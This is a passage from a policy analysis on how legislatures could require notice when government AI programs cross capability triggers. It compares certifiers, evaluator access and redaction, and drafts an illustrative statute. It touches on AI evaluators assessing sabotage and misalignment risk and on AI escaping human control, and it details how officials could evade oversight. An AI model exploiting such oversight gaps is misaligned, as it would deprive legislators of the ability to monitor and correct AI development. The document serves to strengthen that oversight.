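The two findings should produce separate notices. Otherwise a program could send one early notice about a possible crossing and not have to report the crossing when it happened. The early notice should name the model or project involved, give a range of dates and state what evidence would change the forecast. Committees could then compare the forecasts with what happened. A breakthrough forecast from a director who had made one every six months would deserve less attention than a director's first.

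### How many people should be able to trigger notice

Suppose five officials review the program separately. If it has really crossed a trigger, each recognizes this with probability 0.4. If it has not, each wrongly believes that it has with probability 0.1. When any one of them can start the duty, the program misses a crossing only if all five fail to recognize it:

chance of catching a crossing = 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%

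The same rule produces a false alarm unless all five correctly see nothing:

chance of a false alarm = 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

A majority rule requires at least three of the five to agree. The table compares these rules with two others. Its last column uses the earlier losses of 20 units for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, and an assumed 10% chance at each review that the program has crossed.

| Who can trigger notice | Crossings caught | False alarms when there is no crossing | Average loss per review |
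|---|---|---|---|
| One named official | 40% | 10% | 1.29 |
| Any one of five | 92% | 41% | 0.52 |
| Any two of five | 66% | 8% | 0.75 |
| A majority of five | 32% | 1% | 1.37 |

A majority vote catches fewer crossings than a single official would. Voting improves a group's accuracy when each member is right more often than not, but these officials usually miss a crossing, so requiring three of them to agree mostly removes correct warnings. A majority vote therefore makes the trigger worse, at least for a duty that only requires notice.

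The any-one rule has the lowest average loss in this example, but with quarterly reviews and no crossing, the committees would receive between one and two false alarms a year. If the chance of a crossing at each review fell below about 6%, requiring two officials to agree would be better. The statute could let one official's finding go to the committees' leaders and senior staff, and require a full briefing when a second official agreed.

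Adding more people to an any-one rule soon becomes counterproductive. With 16 people and the same 10% error rate, at least one would raise a false alarm 81% of the time. Anthropic's survey is a rough illustration. The five employees' first answers would have triggered notice under an any-one rule, and METR's later conclusion about Opus 4.6 suggests the notice would have been a false alarm. A majority rule would not have triggered notice, and after the follow-up conversations neither rule would have.

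#### When the officials are not independent

The 92% figure holds only if the officials' mistakes are independent. Suppose that half the time the director makes clear that a notice would be unwelcome, and all five officials keep quiet. The rest of the time they speak freely, and each recognizes a crossing with probability 0.8. Each official still reports 40% of crossings on average, but the any-one rule now catches only 50%, because four more officials don't help when all five are silent.

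If false alarms follow the same pattern, with each official raising one 20% of the time when free to speak, the any-one rule produces false alarms in 34% of reviews. The majority rule produces them in 3% and catches 47% of crossings. Strong shared pressure therefore removes nearly all of the any-one rule's main advantage but leaves most of its false alarms.

Experts can make the same mistake even when nobody pressures them. Five officials who read the same summary, for example, will all miss whatever its author left out. The statute should therefore name people who report to different superiors and whose jobs don't all depend on the director. It should give each of them direct access to the models and raw test results, and require them to answer before they discuss the question with each other. Three people who meet these conditions would be better than ten members of the director's own staff.

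### Making judgment reportable

#### Periodic statements

The simplest way to stop officials from putting off a decision is to require one on a fixed schedule. Every 90 days, each named official would sign a yes-or-no answer to a question such as "Is there at least a 5% chance that the program has reached this capability?" A missing answer would count as a yes. The directors of the US nuclear weapons laboratories already give their personal assessments of the stockpile in annual letters.

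An official then can't avoid the duty by making no determination, because "no" is a statement that someone can check later. It is a federal crime to knowingly make a materially false statement in a document legally required to be submitted to Congress. A prosecutor could rarely prove that an official didn't hold a stated opinion, but an email sent the same week that contradicted it would be strong evidence.

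METR's advice on staff surveys applies almost unchanged to these statements. It recommends neutral wording and letting people give any percentage, or at least offering an option for a chance below 1%. It also asks for a clear account of what access each person had to the model and for how long. If the program wrote the questions, it could introduce the same slant as Anthropic's questionnaire, so the committees should write the questions or put them in the statute.

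An official who answers "no" should also state the conditions that would change the answer. Anthropic's February report similarly listed, in its section on sabotage by AI, developments that would call its reasoning into question for a later model, such as at least five times as many attempts in reinforcement learning as the previous model had. If an official signed a "no" with that condition in March and the program met it in April, the official would have to answer again without waiting for June.

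That requirement matters because fixed dates add delay. If crossings are equally likely on any day, quarterly statements delay notice by 45 days on average and by as many as 90. Officials should also have to correct a statement within a few days of changing their minds.

#### Recorded dissents

If the officials must give a joint answer, the statute can require them to include any disagreements. US intelligence agencies do this in National Intelligence Estimates, their most authoritative joint assessments. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in the estimate, writing that the evidence didn't make a compelling case for this. The Energy Department's experts accepted the general conclusion but disputed that some aluminum tubes Iraq was trying to buy were meant for enriching uranium.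 After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had not restarted the program.

The dissents were in the classified document that Congress received before it voted to authorize the war. But the public version didn't identify the agencies that disagreed, and press accounts later suggested that very few senators had read beyond the classified summary. A dissent in a notice about AI should therefore appear on the first page, with the dissenter's own wording and probability estimate. If four officials put the chance of a crossing at 2% and the head of testing puts it at 60%, legislators who read that page will know to call the head of testing.

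#### Differing opinions from staff

The first person to notice a capability may be an engineer whom the statute doesn't name. Nuclear agencies have procedures for a similar problem. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, an employee who disagrees with an agency position on a safety matter can file a differing professional opinion. A panel that did not make the original decision reviews the opinion, a senior manager responds in writing, and the employee can appeal. Contractors' staff can also use the Energy Department's version, which covers environmental, safety and health concerns. Contractors run most of the department's laboratories, so its process would be a natural model for an AI program there.

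These procedures give a dissenting employee a written answer, but they mainly settle disputes within the agency, and a review can take months. By the time a panel decided whether a model had crossed a trigger, the program might have trained the next one. A notice statute should require that the committees receive a copy of the opinion within days of the employee filing it, and let the agency's response follow when it is ready.

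## Who certifies that a trigger has been crossed

A duty to notify the legislature normally begins only when someone with legal authority finds that the trigger has been crossed, though a dissenting engineer can still warn the committees. That authority combines three powers: to measure what the model can do, to declare that the result crosses the trigger, and to send the notice. Statutes often give two or all three to the same official without saying so. In the 2019 arms sales to Saudi Arabia and its neighbors, for instance, the Secretary of State both declared the emergency and notified Congress, so nobody else had to agree that an emergency existed.

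### The candidates

The people who know most about a program also depend on it most, so no candidate does well on everything.

| Certifier | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's director | Complete | Highest | None | Days |
| Agency head | Complete, through subordinates | Borrowed from staff | Very little | Days, or never |
| Inspector general | Broad right to records | Auditing, rarely AI | Moderate | Months to over a year |
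| Separate government tester | Whatever the statute grants | High, if funded | From the program, not the President | Weeks |
| Cleared outside evaluator | Set by contract or license | High | High, if the program neither picks nor pays it | Weeks to months |
| Legislature's technical staff | Weak for intelligence work | Low at present | Highest | Months |
| No certifier (automatic logs) | Only what the logs record | None needed at the time | Depends on who controls the logs | Minutes to hours |

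The program's director could certify a crossing on the day the results came in. But the director would be reporting on his or her own work, and the notice might lead to hearings or conditions on the budget. The agency head has much the same reason not to certify, and knows less about the model. It makes sense to require both to send a notice when they believe the program has crossed a trigger, as long as neither can stop anyone else from sending one.

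An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a large agency, has a fast channel to Congress. When an inspector general reports an especially serious problem to the agency head, the head must send the report to the relevant committees within seven days and may add comments. However, these offices mostly employ auditors and investigators, and their reviews are slow. The review of the 2019 arms sales came out more than a year after the emergency declaration. The Secretary of Defense can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing certain inquiries, including some that involve intelligence or operational plans.

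Inspectors general are also easier to remove than the law suggests. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those for the Defense and Energy departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. Eight sued, and a federal judge ruled in September that their dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them.

A government testing body such as CAISI would understand the models much better. It could be independent of an Energy Department laboratory, but the same President oversees both. The European Commission can designate a company's model on its own initiative, and this works because the Commission did not build the model.

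The legislature's own staff are the most independent of the executive. In the United States the obvious choice is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO can sue an agency that refuses it records, but not for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and an AI program could easily be designated that way. GAO also has few people who have evaluated frontier models, and Congress stopped funding its specialist Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The lack of expertise is easier to fix than the lack of access, because a legislature could afford a team the size of the one METR used at Anthropic.

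Software that monitors automatic logs can send the notice as soon as a program's total compute passes a threshold or someone removes human approval from a listed action, without waiting for a person to certify it. This only works for events a computer can record without interpreting them. Someone also has to check that the logging software covers every cluster, and that person should not work for the program.

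### The Pentagon's test director

Congress created the office of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after complaints that the armed services tested their own weapons too leniently. The director judges whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions. Because the director works for the department whose weapons he or she reviews, the position resembles that of an AI certifier inside the executive branch.

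Section 139 of title 10 of the U.S. Code protects the director in several ways. The President appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent, and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. The armed services carry out the tests, but the director can send observers and see any department record he or she considers necessary. The director can't run developmental testing, which helps engineers improve a weapon before it is finished, and so never has to judge a weapon that his or her own office helped fix. A related section of the U.S. Code bars contractors who helped develop a system from setting the criteria for evaluating it.

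The director's annual report goes to the Secretary of Defense and Congress at the same time, so the Secretary has no chance to soften it before Congress sees it. The director must ask the armed services for comments and attach them as an appendix, but sets the deadline and can issue the report without late comments. When the director sends a classified report, or an unclassified one with restrictions on sharing, Congress must also receive a version without restrictions.

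An AI certifier would need to report to Congress sooner. The director's annual report is due by January 31 and covers the fiscal year that ended the previous September, so Congress might not read about an October test for almost 16 months. In the meantime, the director also reports on individual major weapons before full production and must answer requests from Congress, but legislators can't ask about a capability they don't know about.

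#### The 2025 cuts

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office without any change to its statute. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. He ordered the office to eliminate any function that was redundant or not required by statute, and to keep only 30 civilians and 15 military staff. According to the news site DefenseScoop, the office previously had 82 civilians and 12 military staff, so the order cut the civilian workforce by 63% and the total by about half. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) also cites a press report of an 80% budget cut.

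The statute entitles the director to "sufficient" professional staff but gives no number, so the Secretary could argue that 45 people were sufficient. The 2026 text of the U.S. Code also lets the director bring in federally funded research centers, but only if the Secretary provides the money.

GAO's review *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), requested in a Senate committee report, appeared 13 months after the memo. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that the cuts meant weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they worked and survived. An understaffed AI certifier could likewise fail to report a capability, without hiding anything, because it had never tested for it.

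POGO, a watchdog group, found that the office's annual reports had also become far less accessible to the public, and it put copies in its own archive. The Pentagon stopped publishing the reports in August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Section 139 requires the director to send the report to Congress but does not require anyone to publish it.

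The memo spared only what the law required, so a notice statute could guard against similar cuts by setting a minimum number of technical staff, giving the certifier its own budget line and listing each of its functions. The budget line alone would not be enough. Section 139 already requires a separate statement of the test director's funding, which lets Congress see a proposed cut but does not prevent one. Treating a missing certification as a crossing, like a missing test result, would help more, because an executive that left the certifier short of staff would then have to send more notices.

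### The stockpile letters

The heads of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces, each assess the nuclear stockpile every year. In December 2025, Congress moved this requirement from section 2525 of title 50 of the U.S. Code to section 6117 of title 10, *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*.

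Each official assesses the weapons they are directly responsible for and reports by December 1. The report must state whether any problem requires an underground nuclear test and identify anything that made it harder to reach an accurate judgment. By February 1, the Secretaries of Defense and Energy must send every report to the President "without change". The Secretaries can attach their own comments and conclusions, and so can the President, who must forward everything to Congress by March 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, also says the Secretaries pass on the reports unaltered.

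If the President misses the March deadline, the laboratory heads and the commander must brief the congressional defense committees by March 30. The President can therefore delay the assessments by about two weeks but can't lawfully suppress them. A notice statute could copy this provision almost word for word, with deadlines in days. Under the stockpile law, Congress could wait 104 days after the December deadline for the reports, or 119 if it has to rely on the briefing. That is too slow for models that change every month, though it may be acceptable for warheads that have been in service for decades.

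The law deals with the laboratories' lack of independence by making them check each other. Each laboratory head must set up a "red team" that includes experts from both of the other laboratories. The team challenges the assessment, and the head must summarize the team's findings in the report. The government can also ask experts from one weapons-design laboratory to evaluate a warhead that the other laboratory is responsible for, using all the test data and their own calculations.

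An AI program could use the same method if the government had several capable laboratories. If the government put all its best people and chips in one place, no rival laboratory could provide a red team, and the statute would have to require experts from companies or universities. A personal letter is also probably less reliable evidence from the head of an AI program, who may face new restrictions after reporting a dangerous capability, whereas a laboratory head who reports a problem with a warhead may receive money to fix it.

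### Outside evaluators and redaction

METR's assessment at Anthropic shows that an outside evaluator can learn a lot but may be able to pass on little of it. METR had unusually good access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like" and says it is meant to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. It also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company.

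METR has shown it will disagree with Anthropic in public. In May, METR concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion about the risk from automated research. But Anthropic decides whether to let evaluators in, and it invited METR to do the work, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A government program that didn't want an evaluator could decline to invite one, so the statute would have to give evaluators a right of entry.

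METR's experience also suggests that an evaluator with more access may face more redaction. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or remove any part of it. They relied only on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic removed nothing. Anthropic heavily redacted the later assessment, which drew on far more of the company's data. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

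Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. Still, readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that trust is a poor basis for safety standards. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator can "verify" little in the way an accountant verifies a balance sheet. When experts have to rely on judgment, others need to see the evidence to challenge that judgment.

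The evidence in a government program would often be classified, and the executive would decide what to classify. If a notice statute copied METR's terms, the program could withhold the evidence and send the committees only a one-line verdict. The committees couldn't tell whether a finding of "not crossed" came from strong tests or weak ones, or whether another expert would have reached the opposite conclusion.

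There is much less reason to redact a report when its reader is a legislative committee. Anthropic was keeping information from competitors, who can read anything METR publishes. Committee members and cleared staff already handle secrets about weapons and intelligence. The executive can reasonably limit how many of them see the weights or the exact method for making a weapon, but it doesn't need to hide a test score or a forecast from all of them.

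The statute should therefore give the committees the certifier's full report and allow redactions only in versions for a wider audience. The program could add comments, as the Secretaries do with the stockpile letters, but couldn't delete anything. If some detail were too sensitive even for most cleared staff, the certifier could show it to a few named members in a secure room and list it in the report for the others. The certifier should also be able to tell the committees, without the program's permission, that the program had denied it access. An executive might still claim privilege over some documents, as the State Department did with the arms sales report. A statute can't fully prevent that dispute, but it can make sure that legislators know what was withheld.

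Even a certifier with full access could not be sure that the program had shown it everything. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the top two not yet feasible. Auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the organization they audit only at the highest level. An outside certifier's finding that a trigger has not been crossed would therefore rest on what the program showed it, and the notice should say so.

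### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would make outside evaluation a licensed profession. It would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire an independent verification organization. The organization would assess whether the developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risks, including those from models it used only internally.

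Several of the bill's rules would work well for a state program. The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the verifier would have to report any material limits on that access. The verifier would send regular reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If new information invalidated an earlier favorable finding, the verifier would have seven days to send a supplemental report. It would have at most 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. A named person would sign each regular report, certifying that it was accurate and omitted nothing material.

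Under the conflict-of-interest rules, applicants for a license would have to disclose their funding and revenue, audit their own staff and leadership for conflicts, and demonstrate independence from the AI industry. GAO would report every year on whether the verifiers were in fact independent. None of these provisions requires independence from the government. A firm that earned all its money from Pentagon contracts could satisfy them, although it would be a poor choice to certify a Pentagon model.

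The licensor raises a similar problem. Licenses would be issued and revoked by the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. That arrangement is normal for regulating companies, but for a government program it would let the executive decide who was qualified to report on the executive.

An official could use the grounds for revocation against a verifier that had just sent Congress an unwelcome report. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out not to control catastrophic risk adequately, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. This is a good incentive, because a verifier protects its license by reporting problems. But the Under Secretary would also have to revoke a license on finding that advances in technology had made the verifier's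 methods obsolete. Tests in this field saturate within months, so an official could make that finding about almost any verifier.

The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assess, unless willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity makes it easier to recruit verifiers and lets them speak frankly. But it also makes losing their license the main penalty for careless work, so it matters more who controls the licenses.

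Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for companies, modeled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies. The government would approve its standards, but the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation on its own. It would be somewhat better protected from executive influence than a Commerce Department official, though the executive could still influence it through the standards.

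Congress could also choose the evaluator itself, within limits set by the Supreme Court. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court held that people appointed by Congress can investigate and inform but can't enforce the law. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), it held that the head of GAO can't exercise executive power because Congress can remove that official. An evaluator chosen by Congress could therefore test a model and report the result to the committees, but probably couldn't order a laboratory to stop training. Testing and reporting are most of what Congress needs for a duty that only requires notice. The executive would still control access to the laboratory, so the statute should make the program's funding depend on letting the evaluator in.

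### The AGI panel in the OpenAI-Microsoft agreement

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI shows what can happen when parties name a certifier without defining what it must certify. Microsoft's early investment gave it rights to OpenAI's technology, but not to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

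The announcement did not define AGI, name the experts or describe a test. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but a panel applying that definition would have to decide which work counted, how much was "most", and whether a system that needed occasional help was autonomous. With billions of dollars at stake, each company would have had good reason to dispute the wording before the panel, so appointing experts would not have resolved the disagreement.

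The panel never had to decide, because OpenAI had made no declaration for it to verify when the companies changed the terms in April 2026. Under the new terms, the revenue payments continue through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, with a cap on the total. The companies now rely on a date and a sum of money, which an accountant can check, instead of a capability that would have been hard to establish.

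A legislature can't replace its trigger entirely with a date, because it wants to know about a capability when it appears. But it shouldn't copy the agreement's panel, which could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. OpenAI had an incentive to declare early because a declaration would have benefited it, and the panel protected Microsoft from that. An executive that owes notice has the opposite incentive, to declare too late or not at all. A panel that could only confirm the executive's declaration would block some false alarms but wouldn't catch late or missing declarations. A certifier under a notice statute must be able to start an inquiry and reach a finding without waiting for the program to declare anything.

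### Separating the powers

If one office measures capabilities, declares that a trigger has been crossed and sends the notice, it can keep the committees from being notified by postponing a test, interpreting the trigger narrowly after seeing the result, or leaving a finished notice unsent. The committees would see nothing in any of these cases, and an investigator who looked into it later would have only that office's records to go on.

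Suppose instead that a testing body measures the capability, a panel declares whether the trigger has been crossed, and the agency head sends the declaration to Congress. The testing body would have a dated result that it could show to Congress, and the panel would have a record of its reasons. The agency head could then hide a crossing only if the testing body and the panel also stayed quiet.

The usual objection to splitting the powers among several offices is that it adds delay, which is correct when each office has to wait for the one before it. Splitting them can also make notification less likely if every office has a veto. If each of the three offices had an independent 20% chance of withholding notice of a crossing, the notice would get through only 0.8³ = 51% of the time, compared with 80% for a single office with the same chance of withholding it.

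The delay and the vetoes would disappear if the testing body sent its result to the committees and the panel at the same time, as the Pentagon's test director does with the annual report. The committees would then receive 80% of the results, whatever the panel and the agency head did. If a second testing body also reported directly, they would receive at least one result 96% of the time, provided the two bodies failed independently.

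Sending results directly would also be faster. In the earlier 74-day example, the committees would have the raw result on day 30. With ability doubling every 105 days, the model would have improved about 1.2-fold by then, compared with 1.6-fold by the time of the formal notice.

Direct reporting has its own drawbacks. The committees would sometimes receive a result that the panel later rejected, and they would need staff who could interpret a confidence interval. Testers who knew that every result went to Congress might write less down, or run informal trials until they were sure of the answer. The statute could limit this by requiring direct reports only for scheduled tests with methods fixed in advance, and by letting the certifier inspect the records of any informal trial of the same capability.

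The formal declaration would still matter because it could start duties that a raw score should not, such as a full briefing or a written plan for safeguards. The panel could have 14 days to make the declaration. If it missed that deadline, the testing body's result would stand as the declaration. The agency head would have two days to send it on with comments, and if the agency head did not, the panel would send it directly. Disagreement among the offices could therefore delay the declaration by at most 16 days, and the committees would already have the test result.

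## Combining triggers in one statute

Each kind of trigger has different weaknesses, so a statute that uses several can catch what a single trigger would miss. The table rates the five kinds as applied to a government program, assuming someone outside the program runs the tests.

| Trigger | Objectivity | Resistance to manipulation | Speed | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High: logs give the total once the statute defines what counts | Medium: cumulative counting defeats split runs, but distillation stays under the line | High: staff know the figure before training starts | Low: some frontier models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations |
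| Loss and capability indexes | Medium: an index depends on the choice of benchmarks | Low: a state laboratory loses no customers by scoring badly | Medium: an index has to wait for a testable model | Medium: an index tracks general strength, but loss misses reinforcement learning |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Medium: a captured flag is clear, but "significant help" is not | Medium: outside testers still depend on the access they get | Medium: one to two weeks per model, much longer for trials with people | High: they test the abilities that worry legislators |
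| Automation of AI research | Low: estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ran from 1.1 to 2.9 | Medium: staff can redefine code counts, but permission changes leave a record | Low: a trend takes months to confirm | High: faster research shortens every other warning |
| Experts' judgment | Low: honest experts disagree | Low: superiors can discourage a finding | High: insiders use a model first | Medium: insiders notice untested strengths but also misjudge models |

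### Any one, any two or all

A statute could require notice when a program crosses any one of these triggers, or only when it has crossed all of them. Suppose that when a program really gains a dangerous capability, the compute trigger catches it 30% of the time, the index 50%, the tests 60%, and the automation and judgment triggers 40% each. When nothing has happened, each trigger raises a false alarm 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the results are:

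| Notice requires | Crossings caught | False alarms when there is no crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 95% | 41% |
| Any two | 73% | 8% |
| All five | 1.4% | 0.001% |

The all-required rule is even worse than it appears from these invented numbers, because notice is delayed until the last trigger is met, and a program can prevent notice by leaving out a single measurement.

In practice, the triggers' errors are partly linked. For example, weak elicitation lowers both a model's index score and its test results. A computing log and the opinion of a head of testing usually go wrong for different reasons, so adding a different kind of trigger helps a drafter more than adding another benchmark.

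The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 already requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when an expensive weapons program's costs exceed any one of several thresholds, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar structure for AI audits, with one threshold for general capability and others for particular dangers, any of which would suffice.

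The act also distinguishes two levels of cost increase. An increase of 15% over the current estimate requires notice, while one of 25% also requires the department to justify continuing the program. A statute on AI could likewise require a short notice when a program crosses one trigger and a full briefing when it crosses two. But it should not copy the act's scope. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025), the act excludes any "highly sensitive classified program", which could include a secret AI project.

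### Putting the triggers in sequence

The triggers produce information at different times. A compute trigger can give legislators notice before training begins. Tests then show what the model can do, measures of automation show how fast the program is moving, and staff can report anything those measurements miss.

Bommasani and colleagues would use compute, if at all, as an inexpensive initial filter to decide which developers deserve closer attention, and Ansari calls it a useful pre-screen. For companies, such a filter spares small developers the expense of testing. A notice statute should not limit testing to models above the compute line, because a program could then build a strong model below the line without anyone having to examine it. Each trigger should therefore work even if no earlier one has fired.

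### Presumption and rebuttal

A model can cross a numerical threshold without having the capability that the threshold is meant to indicate. A statute can handle this by presuming that a model above the threshold has the capability unless a named certifier rebuts the presumption in writing. The presumption stands if the certifier does nothing, so delay doesn't help a program avoid notice. The EU's AI Act uses this kind of presumption for companies' models above its compute threshold.

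The Nunn-McCurdy Act has a harsher presumption. After a critical cost overrun, the Pentagon must end the program unless the Secretary of Defense, who runs the department buying the weapon, certifies that it should continue. The fact sheet *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* objects that the Secretary can reinstate a program no matter how large its overruns are.

In a notice statute, the power to rebut a test result that crosses a capability threshold should belong to a certifier outside the program, and the committees should receive both the result and the rebuttal. A rebuttal could then spare the program a full briefing, but the committees would still know about the result. The certifier should have to show that the chance of a real crossing is below a stated figure, such as 5%, and not just claim that the test was unrepresentative.

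### An illustrative clause

The following clause is hypothetical, and its numbers are examples. It is worded as a drafter might plausibly write it, including some mistakes that the imagined programs below will reveal.

> **Illustrative clause, first draft**
>
> (a) *Triggers.* The program shall notify the committees when:
>
> (1) it schedules training that will bring a model's total training compute, including training by others, above 10²⁵ operations;
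>
> (2) the top of a model's score range on the certifier's capability index is at least 10 points above the score of the public model named in the annex;
>
> (3) a test cannot rule out a dangerous capability listed in the annex, or a model that the program trains or uses goes 30 days without a valid test result;
>
> (4) the program's index scores rise over any six months at 1.5 times the reference rate or faster, or the program removes human approval from an action listed in the annex; or
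>
> (5) the director finds at least a 5% chance that a model has a capability listed in the annex.
>
> (b) *Certifier.* An agency outside the program shall run the tests, compute the index, and send each result to the program and the committees at the same time. A crossing under (2), (3) or (4) stands unless the certifier rebuts it within 14 days, in writing and with reasons. The committees shall receive the rebuttal.
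>
> (c) *Clock.* Notice is due within seven days after any senior official of the program knew, or with ordinary care would have known, that the program had crossed a trigger.
>
> (d) *Related work.* All training of versions of the same model counts toward one total, whether the program, another agency or a contractor does it.
>
> (e) *Regular statement.* Every 90 days the director shall state in writing to the committees that the program has crossed no trigger, or list those it has crossed. A missing statement counts as a crossing.
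>
> (f) *Revision.* The Secretary may change any number in this section 60 days after sending the committees the new number and the reasons for it.

The clause omits pretraining loss because the index measures general capability and also captures gains from reinforcement learning.

The clock in (c) avoids a weakness in a law that already covers part of the Energy Department. The National Nuclear Security Administration must notify the defense committees when a construction project will cost more than 125% of its baseline, but the 30-day deadline runs from the agency's own determination that it will. In September 2025, GAO reported that seven of 14 projects had exceeded that limit or were likely to, but the agency had sent only two notices, both months late. Department documents showed in November 2022 that two of three parts of a uranium plant in Tennessee would exceed the limit and that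 the third would come close. As of June 2025, the agency had sent a formal notice about only one of the three.

Officials told GAO that they had been waiting to set new baselines, which can take months or years. They also said they had kept the committees informed through monthly reports and emails. Even if they had, that did not satisfy the law. If a notification deadline starts only when the agency makes a determination, the agency can wait almost indefinitely for better figures.

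Other rules require reporting earlier. The U.S. Code's *Cost Growth—Unit Cost Reports (Nunn-McCurdy)* requires a weapons program's manager to alert a superior when there is "reasonable cause to believe" that costs have crossed a threshold. The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred.

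Paragraph (d) responds to the thousands of small arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that fell below the threshold for notifying Congress. The State Department OIG's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) reports that in 2018 and 2019 an under secretary told the Secretary of State that the department intended to approve more small transfers of parts for guided munitions, despite Congress's holds on larger ones. These approvals were lawful because nothing required the department to add the transfers together.

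### Four hypothetical programs

#### Reinforcement learning on an open-weight model

On March 1, 2027, a laboratory downloads an open-weight model that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train and reserves a tenth of a 25,000-chip cluster. It runs reinforcement learning from March 8 to April 12, adding 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The total of 8 × 10²⁴ is too low to set off the compute trigger, and the model isn't strong enough overall to set off the index trigger.

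The certifier's first test result arrives on April 7 and shows nothing alarming. On April 10 the model becomes good enough at breaking into computer networks to cross a level in the annex. The next result, on May 7, can't rule that capability out, and the certifier sends it to the committees the same day. The test trigger therefore fires first, and legislators learn of the crossing 27 days after it happens.

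That is tolerable, but the laboratory knew on March 1 that it was about to train the model heavily. The drafter could add to (a)(1):

> or it schedules more than 10²⁴ operations of further training on a model that it obtained from elsewhere;

Notice would then be due by March 8, 33 days before the crossing. The notice would describe only the laboratory's plans, but the committees could ask the certifier to test the model sooner.

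#### Postponed tests

A different program begins using a new model on June 1, 2027. It notified the committees of the training run months earlier, so the compute trigger has already fired. On June 10 the model crosses a level in the annex. The certifier asks for access, and the program replies that its test environment won't be ready until September.

Under (a)(3), the missing result counts as a crossing on July 1, and notice is due by July 8, so the program gains nothing by postponing the test. But the draft has a loophole. On June 28, the program could retire the model and replace it with a slightly retrained version under a new name, which would have its own 30 days for testing. If the program did this every month, no test would ever be due, and the director could truthfully leave trigger (3) out of the regular statement.

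The drafter can close the loophole by attaching the deadline to the weights instead of the name:

> For this purpose, a model and every version trained from its weights are one model.

The July 1 deadline then applies no matter what the program calls the model. The certifier could still rebut the presumption that the threshold was crossed, but that would require evidence it could get only with access.

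Programs have less reason to postpone tests if crossing a trigger carries no penalty. Officials at the nuclear agency told GAO that, under two provisions of law, officials and contractors who report cost growth may risk losing their bonuses and awards, which could discourage timely reporting. A notice statute should penalize late or missing notices but not the crossing of a trigger.

#### Gradual automation

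A third program improves at the reference rate until January 1, 2027. Each month after that, AI takes over a little more of the program's research, and the pace of improvement rises by 5% of the reference rate. Nobody removes human approval from a listed action, and no single test result stands out.

The pace reaches 1.5 times the reference rate on November 1, 2027. The certifier measures a six-month average, which lags by about three months, so its estimate doesn't reach 1.5 until February 1, 2028, when the true pace is already 1.65. Notice is due by February 8. The automation trigger fires first, nearly seven months before the pace doubles on September 1.

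This depends on the certifier computing the index. IFP, a think tank, noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested its models had begun to improve faster, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup. If the program could choose between two such measures, it could choose the one that required no notice.

Paragraph (f) creates a more serious problem. Suppose that on October 1, 2027, the Secretary tells the committees that the whole field has accelerated and that the reference rate should rise by 40%. The change takes effect on November 30. The program now has to reach 2.1 times the original rate, and the certifier's estimate doesn't get there until February 1, 2029, five months after the pace doubled.

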